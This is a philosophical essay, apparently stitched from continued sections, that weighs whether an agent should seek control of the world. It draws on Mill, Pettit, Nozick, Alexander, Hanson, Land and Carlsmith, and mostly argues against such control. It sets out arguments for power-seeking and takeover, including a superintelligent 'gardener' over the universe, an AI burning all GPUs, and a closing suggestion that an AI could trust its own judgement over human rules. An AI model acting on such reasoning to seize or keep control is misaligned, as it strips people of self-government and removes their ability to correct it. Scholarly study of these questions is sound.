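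Roko replied that he had meant each agent considered in isolation. A very large number of agents would then reach the same conclusion about what is right. But the conclusion is the same only in its wording, because each agent concludes "I should have power" and "I" refers to a different agent each time. The second step of Roko's argument depends on this confusion, because no single distribution of power is useful to everyone.

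A participant in *[SEQ RERUN] Invisible Frameworks*, a later discussion of Yudkowsky's essay, made the point with the button that gives free energy. A happiness maximiser would press it to give its future self more energy for making people happy. A happiness minimiser would not press a button that gave energy to the maximiser. Another participant offered an example with two switches, where the numbers show how much happiness results:

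| | Second switch off | Second switch on |
|---|---|---|
| First switch off | +1 | −1 |
| First switch on | +3 | −3 |

The first switch works like power, since it raises the stakes of whatever happens next. An agent that will set both switches itself turns the first one on, whether it wants to maximise or minimise happiness. The maximiser then leaves the second off and gets +3, while the minimiser turns it on and gets −3. But if the minimiser sets the first switch and the maximiser sets the second, the minimiser leaves the first one off. It expects the maximiser to leave the second off, which would produce +1 happiness with the first switch off and +3 if the first were on.

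The same reasoning applies to Ruth if she expects her own values to change. Power she gains today would be useless or even harmful to her current values if she preferred cattle when she used it ten years from now.

### How people come to love a means

People do come to want means for their own sake, whether or not they should. The best-known account is in chapter 4 of John Stuart Mill's *Utilitarianism* (1861). Mill says that money is originally desirable only for what it can buy, yet many people come to want money itself, often more than they want to spend it. They first want it as a means to happiness and later count it as part of their happiness. Mill says the same about power and fame, although these also give some pleasure directly. In his view, they are so attractive because they greatly help people to get other things they want.

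In 1937 the psychologist Gordon Allport introduced the term "functional autonomy" for motives that persist after their original purpose is gone. A retired sailor may long for the sea although he first went to sea only to earn a living. A craftsman may still take great care over a job when his income no longer depends on it. Allport thought that much of adult motivation works this way, so that how a motive began doesn't explain why a person has it now.

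Not every means becomes an end. Drivers use their car keys every day for decades without coming to love them, so long use isn't enough. Some apparent cases may be ordinary instrumental desires. A miser who seems to love money for its own sake may really be afraid of poverty. One test is to convince the person that the means no longer leads to the end, as with the radio report that an earthquake had destroyed the chocolate, and see whether they still want the means. Suppose Ruth becomes minister of forests and, after twenty years, learns that the forests will be safe whether or not she resigns. If she can't bring herself to leave, and has no other use for the office, she has probably come to value it for itself.

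Mill's example doesn't support Roko's conclusion. Mill thought that what people desire is the only evidence of what is desirable, so he would count power as part of the happiness of someone who loves it. But other people's happiness counts too, and a love of money or power can make someone harmful to them. Mill therefore approves of these acquired desires only as long as they don't do more harm than good to the general happiness. He contrasts them with the love of virtue, which he thinks people should strengthen as much as they can.

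Organisations can pursue a means after losing sight of the end even if nobody in them values the means for itself. Yudkowsky's *Lost Purposes* (2007) describes a Soviet shoe factory that exceeded its quota by making lots of tiny shoes. The officials above it didn't look closely, because they also wanted to report success. He argues that this happens because a large organisation can reward only what it can measure now, which is usually an intermediate step. American schools, for example, spent so much time preparing for compulsory tests that in one survey of the San Francisco Bay Area, 80 per cent of primary teachers said they taught science for less than an hour a week.

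This matters for control of the world because nobody could win or keep that control alone. Ruth would need a party, a treasury and probably an army, and she would have to pay people for things she could measure, such as seats won or provinces held. Most of these people wouldn't share her love of forests. Her movement could keep seeking power long after the forests were safe, even if Ruth still saw power only as a means.

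### Whether competition selects for it

A love of power might also spread because agents that have it defeat those that don't. The British philosopher Nick Land argues that the drives on Omohundro's list are the only terminal values that matter in the long run. He thinks every end nature has produced is an exaggerated means. People enjoy sugar for its own sake, for instance, because it gave their ancestors energy. Land considers the drive to become more intelligent the most important, because an intelligence devoted to improving itself will outcompete one that also serves some outside purpose, such as human welfare. He dismisses the objection that this would doom humanity as an expression of fear rather than an argument.

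Competition could have this effect. Suppose two agents start with equal wealth. One reinvests all its gains, and its wealth grows by 5 per cent a year. The other spends a tenth of its gains on forests, and its wealth grows by 4.5 per cent a year. After a century the first agent has about 62 per cent of their combined wealth, and after a thousand years more than 99 per cent.

But the second agent falls behind because it spends money on forests, not because it cares about them. If it reinvested everything now and planned to save the forests later, it would keep up. During the competition, nobody could tell it from an agent that loved wealth for its own sake. Selection therefore favours agents that *pursue* power, and an agent can do that for the sake of almost any distant goal. One critic of Land similarly argues that even if an agent wants only to preserve itself, that self may include a commitment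 to bringing about something else, and the agent will then act much as if that other thing were a terminal value.

A good answer from Land's side is that the time to use the accumulated means may never come. If competition continues forever, a patient forest-lover can never safely divert resources to saving a tree, and its love of forests makes no difference to anything. One participant in the earlier debate asked Tyler's side what use it would be to fill the future with means if they almost never achieved their ends. The reply was that we must choose between giving up a few of the things we value and risking the loss of many more. That may be good advice for an agent in danger, but its purpose is to protect those other values, so it gives no reason to drop them altogether.

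One of the main disagreements in a 2026 forum debate about Land's ideas, and in the exchanges that led up to it, was whether competition must continue forever. A critic thought agents could simply decide to stop competing. A body's immune system can defeat infections, and a world government could in principle choose what happens to the accessible universe. A defender of Land doubted that either would limit variation and selection, and thought the only alternative was stagnation. The immune system is a better example for the critic than it may seem, because even temporary protection gives people several decades to do things other than fight bacteria.

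The selection argument could even give an agent a reason to seek control. If competition will gradually eliminate everyone who spends resources on forests, Ruth might want to control the world to end the competition. A treaty or a democratic world republic might also end it. Whichever she chose, she would want the competition to end for the sake of the forests.

A prediction about which values will win doesn't show that they deserve to win. The defender of Land thought the winning values would deserve it. He said a universe full of paperclips would be worthless, while one organised around growing intelligence could go on producing new value. When asked what he meant by "value", he said interesting things, as judged by the most intelligent agent available. This standard will appeal to people who already admire intelligence above everything else, but others have no reason to accept it.

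### What a means leaves alone

Wanting power as a means and wanting it as an end can lead to very different behaviour. John Wentworth and David Lorell explain why in *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing Than Terminal Goals* (2025). Someone whose only terminal value is to bake a chocolate cake won't care if the oven melts once the cake is done. But if he has to get cocoa first, he will take care not to break the oven or the eggs on the way, since he needs them for the cake. So he seeks cocoa within limits that he would ignore if cocoa were all he wanted.

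They extend this to a restaurant kitchen that several cooks share. If each cook cared only about his own dish, he might take everyone else's ingredients and wreck the stove. If all the dishes are means to running the restaurant, each cook has reason to leave the kitchen usable for the others.

The same limits apply to Ruth as long as she wants power only as a means:

| Situation | Power as a means to saving forests | Power as an end |
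|---|---|---|
| Winning would burn the forests | She gives up the attempt | She may go ahead |
| Reserves turn out to work better | She switches to reserves | She keeps seeking power |
| The forests become safe for good | She can resign | She stays in office |
| Her methods would ruin her neighbours' trust | She counts the loss, because she needs their help | She counts it only if it weakens her |

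These limits protect only things the baker has a use for. Because she wants cocoa as a means, she won't ruin her own oven to get it, but this gives her no reason to spare a neighbour's oven that she will never need. The cooks leave one another's ingredients alone because they all work for the same restaurant. Shulman's two agents, one seeking happiness and the other suffering, have no shared purpose, so each could wreck the other's resources without harming its own plans.

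Ruth's limits would also weaken as her power grew. While she depends on her neighbours to keep loggers out, her love of forests gives her a reason to treat them well. Once she controlled the world, she could protect the forests without their help, and that reason would disappear. She would then have a reason to treat them well only if she cared about them for their own sake or accepted some moral limit on what she may do to them.

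## Whether morality can demand or permit it

Moral limits would protect Ruth's neighbours even after she stopped needing their help. Suppose her aims are entirely good, and she wants the forests to survive, malaria to end, and everyone to live a long, happy life. Whether anyone can be sure of having such good values is a separate problem. Other people would still have plans and claims of their own, and several philosophers think Ruth would wrong them by ruling them, however well she did it.

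### A duty to do the most good

Consequentialists hold that whether an act is right depends only on how good its results are. According to the maximising version, an act is right only if no available alternative has a better expected result. This resembles expected-utility theory, except that it counts everybody's good equally, however much the agent cares about it. On this view, if seeking control would do the most good, the agent has a duty to seek it.

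Suppose Ruth can live quietly, which saves nobody, or spend her money on mosquito nets, which saves 1,000 lives. She could also bid for control of the world, with a 1 per cent chance of winning it and saving 10 million lives. The bid would start fighting that kills 20,000 people whether or not she wins. It therefore saves an expected 0.01 × 10,000,000 − 20,000 = 80,000 lives. A maximising consequentialist must conclude that Ruth ought to make the bid, and that buying the nets would be wrong.

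An agent's own feelings hardly matter to the moral question. Ines, the general who hates the idea of ruling, could rationally decline control, but a maximising consequentialist would count her distaste as one person's unhappiness and weigh it against thousands of lives.

Two other kinds of consequentialism are less demanding. Slote applied satisficing to morality as well as to rationality, so that an act is permissible if its results are good enough. Scalar consequentialists, such as Alastair Norcross, rank acts from better to worse and deny that duty begins at any point on the scale.

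| Option | Expected lives saved | Maximising | Satisficing, if 500 is enough | Scalar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live quietly | 0 | Wrong | Wrong | Worst |
| Buy nets | 1,000 | Wrong | Permitted | Better |
| Bid for control | 80,000 | Required | Permitted | Best |

As with satisficing about rationality, a high enough threshold would still require the bid. Scalar consequentialism never requires it, but still ranks it first.

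Neither version gives any more protection to the 20,000 people who would die. In all three theories, their deaths count against the bid, but the total is still positive. People who find the bid monstrous usually object to its being permitted at all, so weakening the duty doesn't answer their objection.

A consequentialist can answer arguments for taking control by disputing their estimates of how much good it would do. Many consequentialists think that because people are biased and have limited time to think, they do more good by respecting rights than by calculating case by case. Carlsmith points out that following this advice takes trust, since the agent must keep to the rule even when breaking it seems to do more good.

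### Alexander's gardener

The most influential moral case for controlling the world is Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). Alexander argues that people wouldn't be free even if no one took control, because unguided competition already controls them. He calls this competition Moloch, after the demon in a poem by Allen Ginsberg.

One of his examples is a lake with 1,000 fish farms, each earning $1,000 a month. Each farm's waste lowers every farm's income by $1, so together the farms earn nothing. A filter that removes the waste would cost each farm $300 a month, and if all of them used one, each would make $700. But an owner who switches his filter off saves $300 and loses only $1, so he makes $999 while the others make $699. If everyone follows him, they all end up with nothing. A ruler who made every owner use a filter would leave each of them $700 a month better off.

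Alexander also makes a version of the argument that competition eliminates whoever spends resources on anything other than competing. In his example, rats live on a crowded island, and those that give up art to look for food outbreed the others until no rat makes art, although none of them wanted it to disappear. He fears that competition, helped by new technology, will eventually eliminate everything humans value in the same way. The only escape he sees is to install a superintelligent AI as "a Gardener over the entire universe who optimizes for human values".

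Alexander says that he wants to rule the universe, but adds "Not personally". He wouldn't object if someone offered him the job, but he would like it to go to humans, or to something that respects them or at least gets along with them. So he claims that there should be a gardener, which doesn't imply that he or his readers should try to become one. In *When "yang" goes wrong* (2024), Carlsmith stresses the difference between accepting power that came without ethical problems and trying to become a dictator. Alexander also admits that central coordination risks producing a Stalin. He calls this a hard trade-off but chooses the gardener by the end of the essay, and Carlsmith takes him to be willing to accept much of that risk.

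Robin Hanson's reply, *Earth a Status Report*, argues that competition is much less destructive than Alexander fears. Animals with brains have competed for at least half a billion years, and Hanson thinks their lives have been worth living on average. Competition has also been the only reliable remedy when a large system decays or destroys itself, and a single world government would have no competitors to replace it. Such a government might also stop people from settling distant places that would be hard to control. For problems like the polluted lake, Hanson recommends trying solutions on a small scale and copying those that work.

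Alexander can answer that a life worth living may still lack what we value most. Hanson accepts some loss of this kind. If his descendants communicated mostly by text and lost interest in music, he wouldn't consider that terrible enough to justify a desperate gamble. He would consider the gamble if he were quite sure that every alternative was nearly worthless. The two therefore disagree mainly about how bad continued competition would be.

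*Slaying Alexander's Moloch* suggests that niceness can win if people are 95 per cent selfish instead of completely selfish. That alone wouldn't save the lake. An owner who switches off his filter gains $299 and costs the other 999 owners $1 each. He would leave it on only if he gave their money at least about 30 per cent of the weight he gives his own. A little goodwill might achieve more if the owners could also fine or shun anyone who polluted.

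The owners could solve the problem themselves by voting for an inspector whom they could later dismiss. So even if Alexander is right about competition, his argument supports coordination, for example by treaty, much more strongly than it supports control by any particular agent. Ruth would still have to show that nobody could arrange the coordination unless she ruled.

### Living under a kind master

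The political philosopher Philip Pettit argues in *Republicanism* (1997) that people can be unfree even if nobody interferes with them. His example is a slave who can do as he likes, but only because his kind master allows it. Pettit calls this domination, which means being subject to someone else's unchecked power to interfere. Everyone on Earth would be dominated in this sense under Ruth's rule.

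Control defeats some values, such as self-government, so an agent that holds them has its own reason to avoid control. But if Pettit's argument is right, Ruth wrongs her subjects by dominating them whether or not she holds such values.

Pettit supports the view by extending an argument from Isaiah Berlin. Berlin held that a prisoner can't make himself free just by losing the desire to leave his cell. Pettit adds that he can't do it by charming the warder into unlocking the door either, since it stays open only while the warder is in a good mood. Ruth's subjects would likewise depend on her mood, so they would be wise to keep her happy.

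Critics such as Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer reply that what matters is how likely interference is. If Ruth were certain never to stop anyone from marrying, travelling or speaking, her subjects would have the same choices as people whom nobody could stop. This is a good reply if the aim is to measure how many choices people have, but it leaves out the relationship between Ruth and her subjects. A citizen can sue a government that closes his newspaper, or vote against it, whereas Ruth's subjects could only ask her to reconsider.

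A second objection is that any state strong enough to protect people from domination could also dominate them. Pettit answers that a state doesn't dominate its citizens if they share control over it equally, through elections, courts and the right to challenge its decisions. Critics respond that a large enough group of citizens could always combine against the rest, so somebody always has the power to dominate. That may be true, but such a group can act only if enough people agree to join and stay in it, while Ruth could act without anyone's agreement.

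Other goods can also outweigh freedom from domination. A mother whose child is dying of malaria, for example, might gladly accept a kind master who could cure the child. But she would be accepting the exchange for herself and her family, whereas Ruth would be making it for eight billion people. Their consent would answer the objection only while they could withdraw it, and Ruth wouldn't control the world if they could effectively do so. If they couldn't, people born later would live under an arrangement they had never agreed to.

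### Mill and the good despot

Mill had considered a ruler like Ruth in chapter 3 of *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861). He thought it a dangerous mistake to say, as people often did, that absolute monarchy would be the best form of government if one could be sure of a good despot. He granted the despot everything his admirers could want, including the nearly superhuman ability to know what was happening in every district and to choose honest officials. He then asked what kind of people would live under such a ruler.

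Mill answers that the despot's subjects would become passive. People develop their judgement by using it on matters that affect them, and the despot would have taken those matters over. They would have no reason to learn about public affairs they could not influence, and someone who can do nothing for his country soon stops caring about it. Mill even thought that in an advanced country a good despotism does more harm than a bad one, because it weakens people's energy and habits of thought more. His example is Augustus, whose rule he says prepared the Romans for Tiberius.

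Ruth might promise to leave most decisions to her subjects and to allow free newspapers and local councils. Mill anticipated this and argued that the public would sooner or later disagree with the despot about something important. If he gave way whenever that happened, he would be a constitutional monarch, not a despot. If he overruled the public, his subjects would learn that their opinions counted only when he shared them, and they would become passive again.

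The best reply is that people can develop their abilities outside politics. Someone with no say over taxes can still raise children, run a business or compose an opera, and many citizens of democracies rarely think about public affairs. Mill's claim about passivity is also an empirical claim about human character, and a consequentialist might well accept a more passive population if Ruth could end malaria. Mill himself, who worked for the East India Company for 35 years, considered despotism legitimate over peoples he called barbarians, as long as it aimed at their improvement. Any ruler convinced of her own superiority can use that exception, since she may think nobody else is ready to govern.

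### Lewis and the generations to come

A ruler of the world could also decide what people want. In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), which Carlsmith examines in *On the abolition of man* (2024), C. S. Lewis imagines that science eventually gives one generation the power to choose the values of all its descendants. He argues that each new power over nature is also a power of some people over others. The last step would therefore be "the rule of a few hundreds of men over billions upon billions of men". He calls the few hundred "the conditioners".

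Lewis doesn't object to parents and teachers influencing children's values, which they have always tried to do. But he thinks teachers used to consider themselves bound by the morality they passed on, which he calls the Tao and considers objective. He compares them to old birds teaching young ones to fly, and the conditioners, who no longer believe in the Tao, to a poultry-keeper raising birds for purposes the birds know nothing about. Lewis concludes that all rule is tyranny unless rulers and ruled both answer to an objective morality.

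Lewis's argument condemns fewer rulers than it first seems to. If Ruth believes in objective values and her values are correct, she may be an old bird in Lewis's sense. Carlsmith notes that if there is no objective morality, the argument also proves too much, since it would make every father who teaches his son to share a small tyrant. A father can't avoid shaping his young child's values, because the child has no settled values for him to consult.

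Carlsmith's main reply is that Lewis confuses changing someone's values with affecting who comes to exist. Suppose a boulder is about to roll onto a button that will create Alice, who wants only paperclips. You divert it to another button that creates Bob, who loves joy and beauty and is glad to exist. This is different from breaking into Alice's house and altering her brain while she sleeps. Although you knew which values Bob would have, he isn't a slave, because he reasons and chooses for himself and nobody forces him to act on his love of joy. According to Carlsmith, earlier people's use of their freedom doesn't leave less of it for later people.

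The reply works for Bob, but Carlsmith admits that one can still choose future people's values tyrannically. A dictator might fill the world with happy copies of himself, all loyal to his regime. None of them would have been brainwashed, and each might be as free as Bob. This still seems wrong, partly because everyone else with a stake in the future lost their say in it. The part of Lewis's complaint that survives is that so few people would choose for so many.

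Carlsmith doesn't think it is safer to leave later values to nature, because nature also produced smallpox and parasitic wasps, and because people are part of nature in any case. Leaving the future to others doesn't avoid human influence either. He would rather that people became much wiser before making such choices, and made them through a fair and inclusive process. Even correct values don't justify every way of spreading them, so a Christian who is certain of his faith needn't approve of the Inquisition.

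### Limits on the means

The 20,000 people who would die in Ruth's bid have a more direct objection than any of these. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick describes people's rights as side constraints on what others may do. Someone who instead treated the protection of rights as a goal, and tried to minimise violations, would kill one innocent person to prevent five murders. Under a side constraint, she may not kill that person, even if the five are murdered as a result.

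This can seem irrational, since anyone who thinks murder is terrible should presumably want fewer murders. Nozick answers that people live separate lives. When Ruth kills one person for the benefit of five others, the six don't form a larger being that gains more than it loses. The person she kills loses the only life they have and gets nothing in return.

Hardly anyone would keep every constraint if the alternative was the end of the world, and Nozick leaves open whether constraints hold in catastrophic cases. A common compromise is that killing an innocent person becomes permissible once it would save some large number of lives, perhaps a million. Carlsmith, who credits the philosopher Will MacAskill with discussing the point, notes that such a threshold gives little protection when the whole future is at stake. Whoever controls the world might determine whether trillions of people ever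 live, so the stakes always pass the threshold. One could respond that only preventing harm counts towards the threshold, not creating extra happy lives. Ruth's bid to end malaria might then still qualify, but a bid to fill other galaxies with people would not.

Side constraints restrict how Ruth may gain and use control, but they don't forbid having it. If she bought the forests, the railways and everything else from willing sellers, she might gain control without violating anyone's rights.

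### Peaceful lovers of paperclips

In *Being nicer than Clippy* (2024), Carlsmith discusses Clippy, an imagined AI that turns everything, including people, into paperclips. He observes that a utilitarian with enough power would have a similar reason to get rid of human bodies, because the same matter could produce far more pleasure in some other form. So wanting to put the universe to better use doesn't by itself make an agent any safer to live with.

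What Carlsmith calls niceness would make it safer. A nice agent gives some weight to other agents' preferences as such. For example, if aliens don't want to die, that is itself a reason not to kill them. He doesn't think every preference deserves support, and mentions those of sadists as an obvious exception.

Carlsmith then imagines a group of kind, law-abiding people who spend their spare money on paperclips, which they stack in neat boxes in their backyards. Liberals would see this as their own business, like collecting stamps or watching bad television at home. Someone who wants to take over these backyards and put them to better use has what Carlsmith calls "meddling preferences". Many theories of what makes the world good imply meddling preferences in this sense, since they evaluate everything that happens everywhere, including in other people's backyards.

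Respecting people's boundaries is different from giving them spare resources, because it limits what an agent may count as its own to give. Suppose Ruth takes control of the Earth and then gives every family a large garden, because she has land to spare. The families may have more land than before, but she has treated all of it as hers to distribute. A ruler who respected boundaries would have left them the gardens they already owned, even if she had a better use for the land. Carlsmith admits that it is often hard to say what belongs to whom, and that an ethic based on boundaries also needs an account of taxation.

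Boundaries don't protect everything that happens behind them. No parent may torture a child at home, and genocide can justify crossing a border. Carlsmith notices that people who argue for taking over an alien world usually imagine aliens that eat their own children or run factory farms. He thinks that if the aliens instead lived peacefully, without suffering, and spent all their resources on paperclips, a human who woke up among them should mostly leave them alone.

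The case becomes harder when the paperclip-lovers lawfully acquire more and more property and influence because they work harder and cooperate better than everyone else. Eventually they will decide what happens to most of the universe. Everyone else will keep a large, secure territory, while distant galaxies will become paperclips. Carlsmith would consider this a catastrophic waste. But nobody has been killed or robbed, and the galaxies never belonged to humanity, so he compares the dispute to two countries racing to settle uninhabited land.

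He therefore distinguishes between defending boundaries against an aggressor, competing with somebody who prefers different things, and becoming an aggressor oneself. Defence may justify violence, but people who merely compete may use only fair means. If every difference in values justified force, people could have peace only if they all valued the same things.

Pettit's argument raises a problem that Carlsmith's three activities don't settle. If the paperclip-lovers became too strong to resist, everyone else would live under a kind master, even though each purchase was fair. A society that wanted to prevent domination could limit how much power any group may acquire, much as competition law can limit a firm that grew large by selling good products. The limit would apply equally to Ruth if she sought control by buying things.

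The essay also discusses people who could take over but choose not to rule alone. Yudkowsky once imagined a team of programmers whose AI could shape the whole future according to their wishes. He advised them to include what all living humans would want on reflection, partly out of fairness and partly to avoid "being a jerk". Carlsmith thinks the same reasons may extend to AIs with moral status if they share the world by then. He warns that if the programmers took control first and then used it to work out whether they were entitled to, they might learn too late that they were not. He compares this to asking a genie for advice while your mother is drowning and being correctly told, after she has died, that you should have saved her.

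### Superman in Metropolis

Defenders of tolerance also want their values to prevail. In a forum discussion about whether anyone should be able to enforce their own values, one participant described a proposal to dismantle the Earth and use its material to collect solar energy. At least one person wants this and at least one doesn't, so somebody's values will prevail. The participant argued that someone who says she only wants a fair vote is in the same position, because she wants her favourite system of government to prevail. Nearly everyone would also abandon that system if the majority voted to murder a quarter of the population.

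Carlsmith concedes that liberalism takes sides, but a victory for tolerance would let stamp collectors and Mormons carry on much as before, whereas a victory for Clippy would turn them into paperclips. A value can also prevail without any one agent in control, because many people can hold it. The participant accepted that one could coherently want no person to be able to overpower everyone else combined.

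The participant then gave the example of Superman, who spends his time rescuing people and arresting criminals in Metropolis. He gives no orders to governments, but he is so fast and strong that he could demand almost anything, so the participant called him the de facto ruler of Earth, though one who interferes little. Anyone who finds this acceptable has no objection to godlike power, only opinions about how to use it, while anyone who doesn't must want Superman not to exist or want some other force that could check him.

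Another participant chose the second option and would happily do without Superman, but would settle for his not intervening. This participant also denied that Superman rules anyone merely by being strong, since ruling would require him to give up the unburdened life he may prefer.

Both participants are partly right. Superman doesn't govern anybody, but if no one can stop him, he controls the world in the sense used here, whatever he does with that control. On Pettit's view he dominates everyone, including people he never meets. Yet he did nothing wrong by being born on Krypton, so a position can be objectionable even if the person in it isn't to blame. He can still give others a way to stop him. In one comic-book story he gives Batman a ring made of kryptonite, the mineral that weakens Superman, in case he ever goes wrong.

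Ruth, however, doesn't have such power yet. She would have to create the position that Superman was born into, and would be responsible for doing so. The example therefore helps to defend someone who finds herself with vast influence and uses it gently, but it does much less to defend someone who sets out to gain it.

### When a worse ruler is on the way

A tyrant who is about to take over the world changes the calculation for a consequentialist. Suppose the tyrant's rule would be worth −100, Ruth's would be worth 60, and a world that nobody controls would be worth 50. If Ruth bids for control, she has a 40 per cent chance of success, and otherwise the tyrant wins, so the bid is worth 0.40 × 60 + 0.60 × (−100) = −36. Joining an alliance that has a 45 per cent chance of stopping him and leaving nobody in control is worth 0.45 × 50 + 0.55 × (−100) = −32.5, so she should join. She should prefer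 her own bid only if the alliance's chance is below about 43 per cent. Because the tyrant's rule would be so bad, each plan's chance of stopping him matters most, and the extra good Ruth could do as ruler matters little.

Someone who accepts side constraints will also care about who gets hurt. In Carlsmith's example, five people break into your house to kill you, and you may kill them all if that is the only way to survive. But if you are dying and can reach the hospital in time only by running over five people in the road, you may not. By the same reasoning, Ruth may fight the tyrant and his soldiers. But taking control of the whole world would also subjugate billions of people who never threatened anybody, and they are more like the people in the road.

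The threat must also be a real attack. If a rival merely has worse taste, as the paperclip-lovers do, she has a reason to compete harder but no right to use force.

Several agents can have the power to block control of the world at once, but only one can have control. For example, several countries can each be strong enough to prevent any of the others from ruling the world. An alliance against a tyrant can therefore share the power to block among its members, so that each is protected from the others as well as from the tyrant.

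The difference between blocking rivals and ruling sometimes nearly disappears, because an agent strong enough to block every rival by itself may already be strong enough to rule. Yudkowsky thinks someone may need to use AI to stop everyone else from building an AI that would destroy the world. To show roughly how much power this would take, he gave the example of burning all the GPUs, the chips that AI systems run on, though he said he didn't advocate doing it. Carlsmith asks what else an agent with that much power could do.

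Even some opponents of despotism would allow temporary control if nothing less would stop the tyrant. Mill accepted temporary dictatorship in extreme emergencies, provided the dictator used all his power to remove whatever prevented the people from being free. He named Solon of Athens and Pittacus of Mytilene as examples. Pittacus is said to have resigned after ten years. Ruth could promise to do the same, but others could not hold her to it unless she had left them enough power to remove her.

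## Whether an agent should trust its own values with control

Even a ruler who means to resign after ten years may have the wrong aims while she rules. Ruth could be mistaken about what is worth wanting, or about why she wants power, and if she controlled the world nobody could overrule her.

### When a small error ruins the result

*Value is Fragile* (Yudkowsky, 2009) claims that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it is shaped by something that reliably inherits human values in detail. Yudkowsky imagines minds that have all but one of those values. A mind that never got bored might replay the best experience it could find forever. Another might want the feelings people enjoy without caring whether they reflect anything real, so it might feel that it had helped a friend when it had no friends. A third might make real discoveries but place no value on conscious experience,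 so nobody would be there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky isn't sure that such a mind is possible.

He thinks that leaving out any one of several values would ruin the future in this way, though leaving out others would not. He also doubts that a very intelligent mind would notice the problem. Most possible maximisers would explore only while exploring was useful, then repeat the best thing they had found, and they would not be making a mistake by their own standards.

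In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), Carlsmith traces the worry to a version of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good guide once people aim at it. Two sets of values can agree about the options people ordinarily face but disagree over the much larger range that a very powerful agent can search.

A simple model of a forest shows how this could happen. Let t be the share of the land packed with as many trees as possible and v the share left to old and varied growth. Suppose the forest's worth is t × v, because neither is any good without the other. At first both are 0.2, so the forest is worth 0.04 and 0.6 of the land is unused. A planner who cares only about the number of trees fills the unused land first, which raises t to 0.8 and the forest's worth to 0.16, fairly close to the maximum of 0.25. But then the planner clears the old growth to plant more trees, until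 t is 1, v is 0 and the forest is worth nothing.

The result depends heavily on the kind of error. A planner who gave trees a weight of 0.6 and old growth 0.4, instead of equal weights, would choose t = 0.6 and v = 0.4. The forest would be worth 0.24, or 96 per cent of the maximum. If worth were t + v, even the planner who ignored old growth would lose nothing. So the argument is strong when an agent leaves out something without which the rest is worthless, but much weaker when it only gets the proportions slightly wrong. Carlsmith credits Katja Grace with a related point, that Yudkowsky's examples are rather special kinds of small difference.

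### The argument turned on human beings

*Value is Fragile* ends by warning that we can't let go of the steering wheel. Carlsmith asks which of us should be holding it. Some of his friends would be content with endless repetition of the best experience, or with a happy simulated life inside a machine. If Yudkowsky is right that these futures are worthless, giving such people control would be about as bad as giving it to something that wanted paperclips.

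People who seem alike can also want opposite things once they have enough power. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. They would agree about most charities, but if they controlled the whole universe, a classical utilitarian might fill it with happiness and a negative utilitarian might empty it of life so that nothing suffers. Scott Alexander compares moral theories to underground trains that share a line through the city centre and then branch off towards different suburbs.

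People's values might converge if everyone thought for long enough, but Carlsmith considers this a strong and convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. Failed predictions can correct a person's false beliefs about the world, but nothing comparable corrects odd values, and careful reflection may make them more consistently odd.

If small differences in values ruin everything, Ruth should trust nobody with control except herself as she is at this moment. She shouldn't trust even her later self, because she might read a book or fall in love next month and come to value something slightly different. Carlsmith presents this conclusion as absurd and says that Yudkowsky doesn't hold it, but thinks that some of Yudkowsky's assumptions push people towards it.

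The reasoning also applies to the present Ruth. She has never worked out exactly what she values, and as ruler she would have to settle thousands of questions she has never considered. If only exactly right values will do, she has no good reason to think that hers are right today. So the argument can't favour her bid over anybody else's. It does show how much a person has to assume about herself before she can want control that nobody could correct.

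### Hanson's complaint

Robin Hanson thinks that people already want too much control over the values of those who come after them. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, Hanson (2023) says people are quick to treat AIs as alien partly out of prejudice and partly out of a fear of change that ignorance makes worse. As Carlsmith reconstructs Hanson's wider argument in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, human values have changed enormously over history, mostly through competition, chance and new technology and only a little through reasoning, and they will keep changing even if nobody builds advanced AI. Anyone who would control AIs to prevent strange values should therefore want to control her own descendants too, yet we are glad that the ancient Greeks didn't make us more like them.

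Carlsmith replies that our being glad proves very little, since nearly everyone is glad to have been created with the values they have. Beings who wanted as much suffering as possible would be glad that we hadn't interfered. A better test is whether the Greeks would approve if they understood everything. Aristotle defended slavery, but if a patient explanation would have changed his mind, making slavery permanent would have been a mistake by his own standards. Hanson can't rely on this answer, because he denies that reasoning did much to change people's values. If the Greeks would have remained horrified however long they reflected, their example gives us no reason to accept a future that would horrify us in the same way.

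Carlsmith also suspects that Hanson exaggerates how horrified the Greeks would be, and thinks Hanson doesn't argue enough for his claim that AIs will have fairly human values. But Carlsmith shares the discomfort about controlling what future people value and thinks we should take it seriously.

The criticism of Hanson's test seems right, but his complaint is still relevant to Ruth. When a later generation disagrees with her, she may not be able to tell whether its values have drifted or whether it has noticed something she missed, as Aristotle's critics noticed something he missed. If she had made her own values permanent, she would have prevented both the drift and the discovery.

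### Why a wish to rule is weak evidence

Ruth's judgement may fail even if her values are sound. *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (Yudkowsky, 2008) suggests that humans evolved to join revolutions sincerely believing themselves better than the corrupt people in charge, and then to become corrupt once they have power. They don't plan to become corrupt. The pattern evolved because ancestors who behaved this way left more descendants.

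His inference, with the steps written out, is roughly this:

1. Humans tend to believe that their own seizure of power would benefit everyone, whether or not it would.
2. A belief that people would hold in either case is poor evidence that it is true.
3. So Ruth's conviction that she ought to seize power gives her little reason to think that she ought to.
4. She will therefore do better by following a rule against cheating to seize power, even when breaking it looks beneficial.

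Suppose that 5 per cent of possible seizures of control would do good. An unbiased judge approves 90 per cent of the good ones and, by mistake, 5 per cent of the bad ones. A seizure she approves then has a 0.045/(0.045 + 0.0475), or about 49 per cent, chance of being good. A biased judge, who may feel just as certain, also approves 90 per cent of the good ones but approves 60 per cent of the bad ones, so a seizure she approves has only a 0.045/(0.045 + 0.57), or about 7 per cent, chance of being good.

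The rule forbids seizing power even when doing so *would* help. If it made an exception for those cases, everyone would claim that theirs was one. A participant in *[SEQ RERUN] Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, a later discussion, argued that a tribe with the strict rule does better than one whose members cheat whenever it benefits the tribe.

Yudkowsky defends the rule entirely by its consequences, like consequentialists who respect rights because they distrust their own calculations. He imagines creatures with the opposite bias, who overestimate the harm they do to others. They would refuse to breathe for fear of using up someone else's oxygen, so they would need a rule to look after themselves. He thinks a well-designed AI need not share the human bias and could trust its own estimates more.

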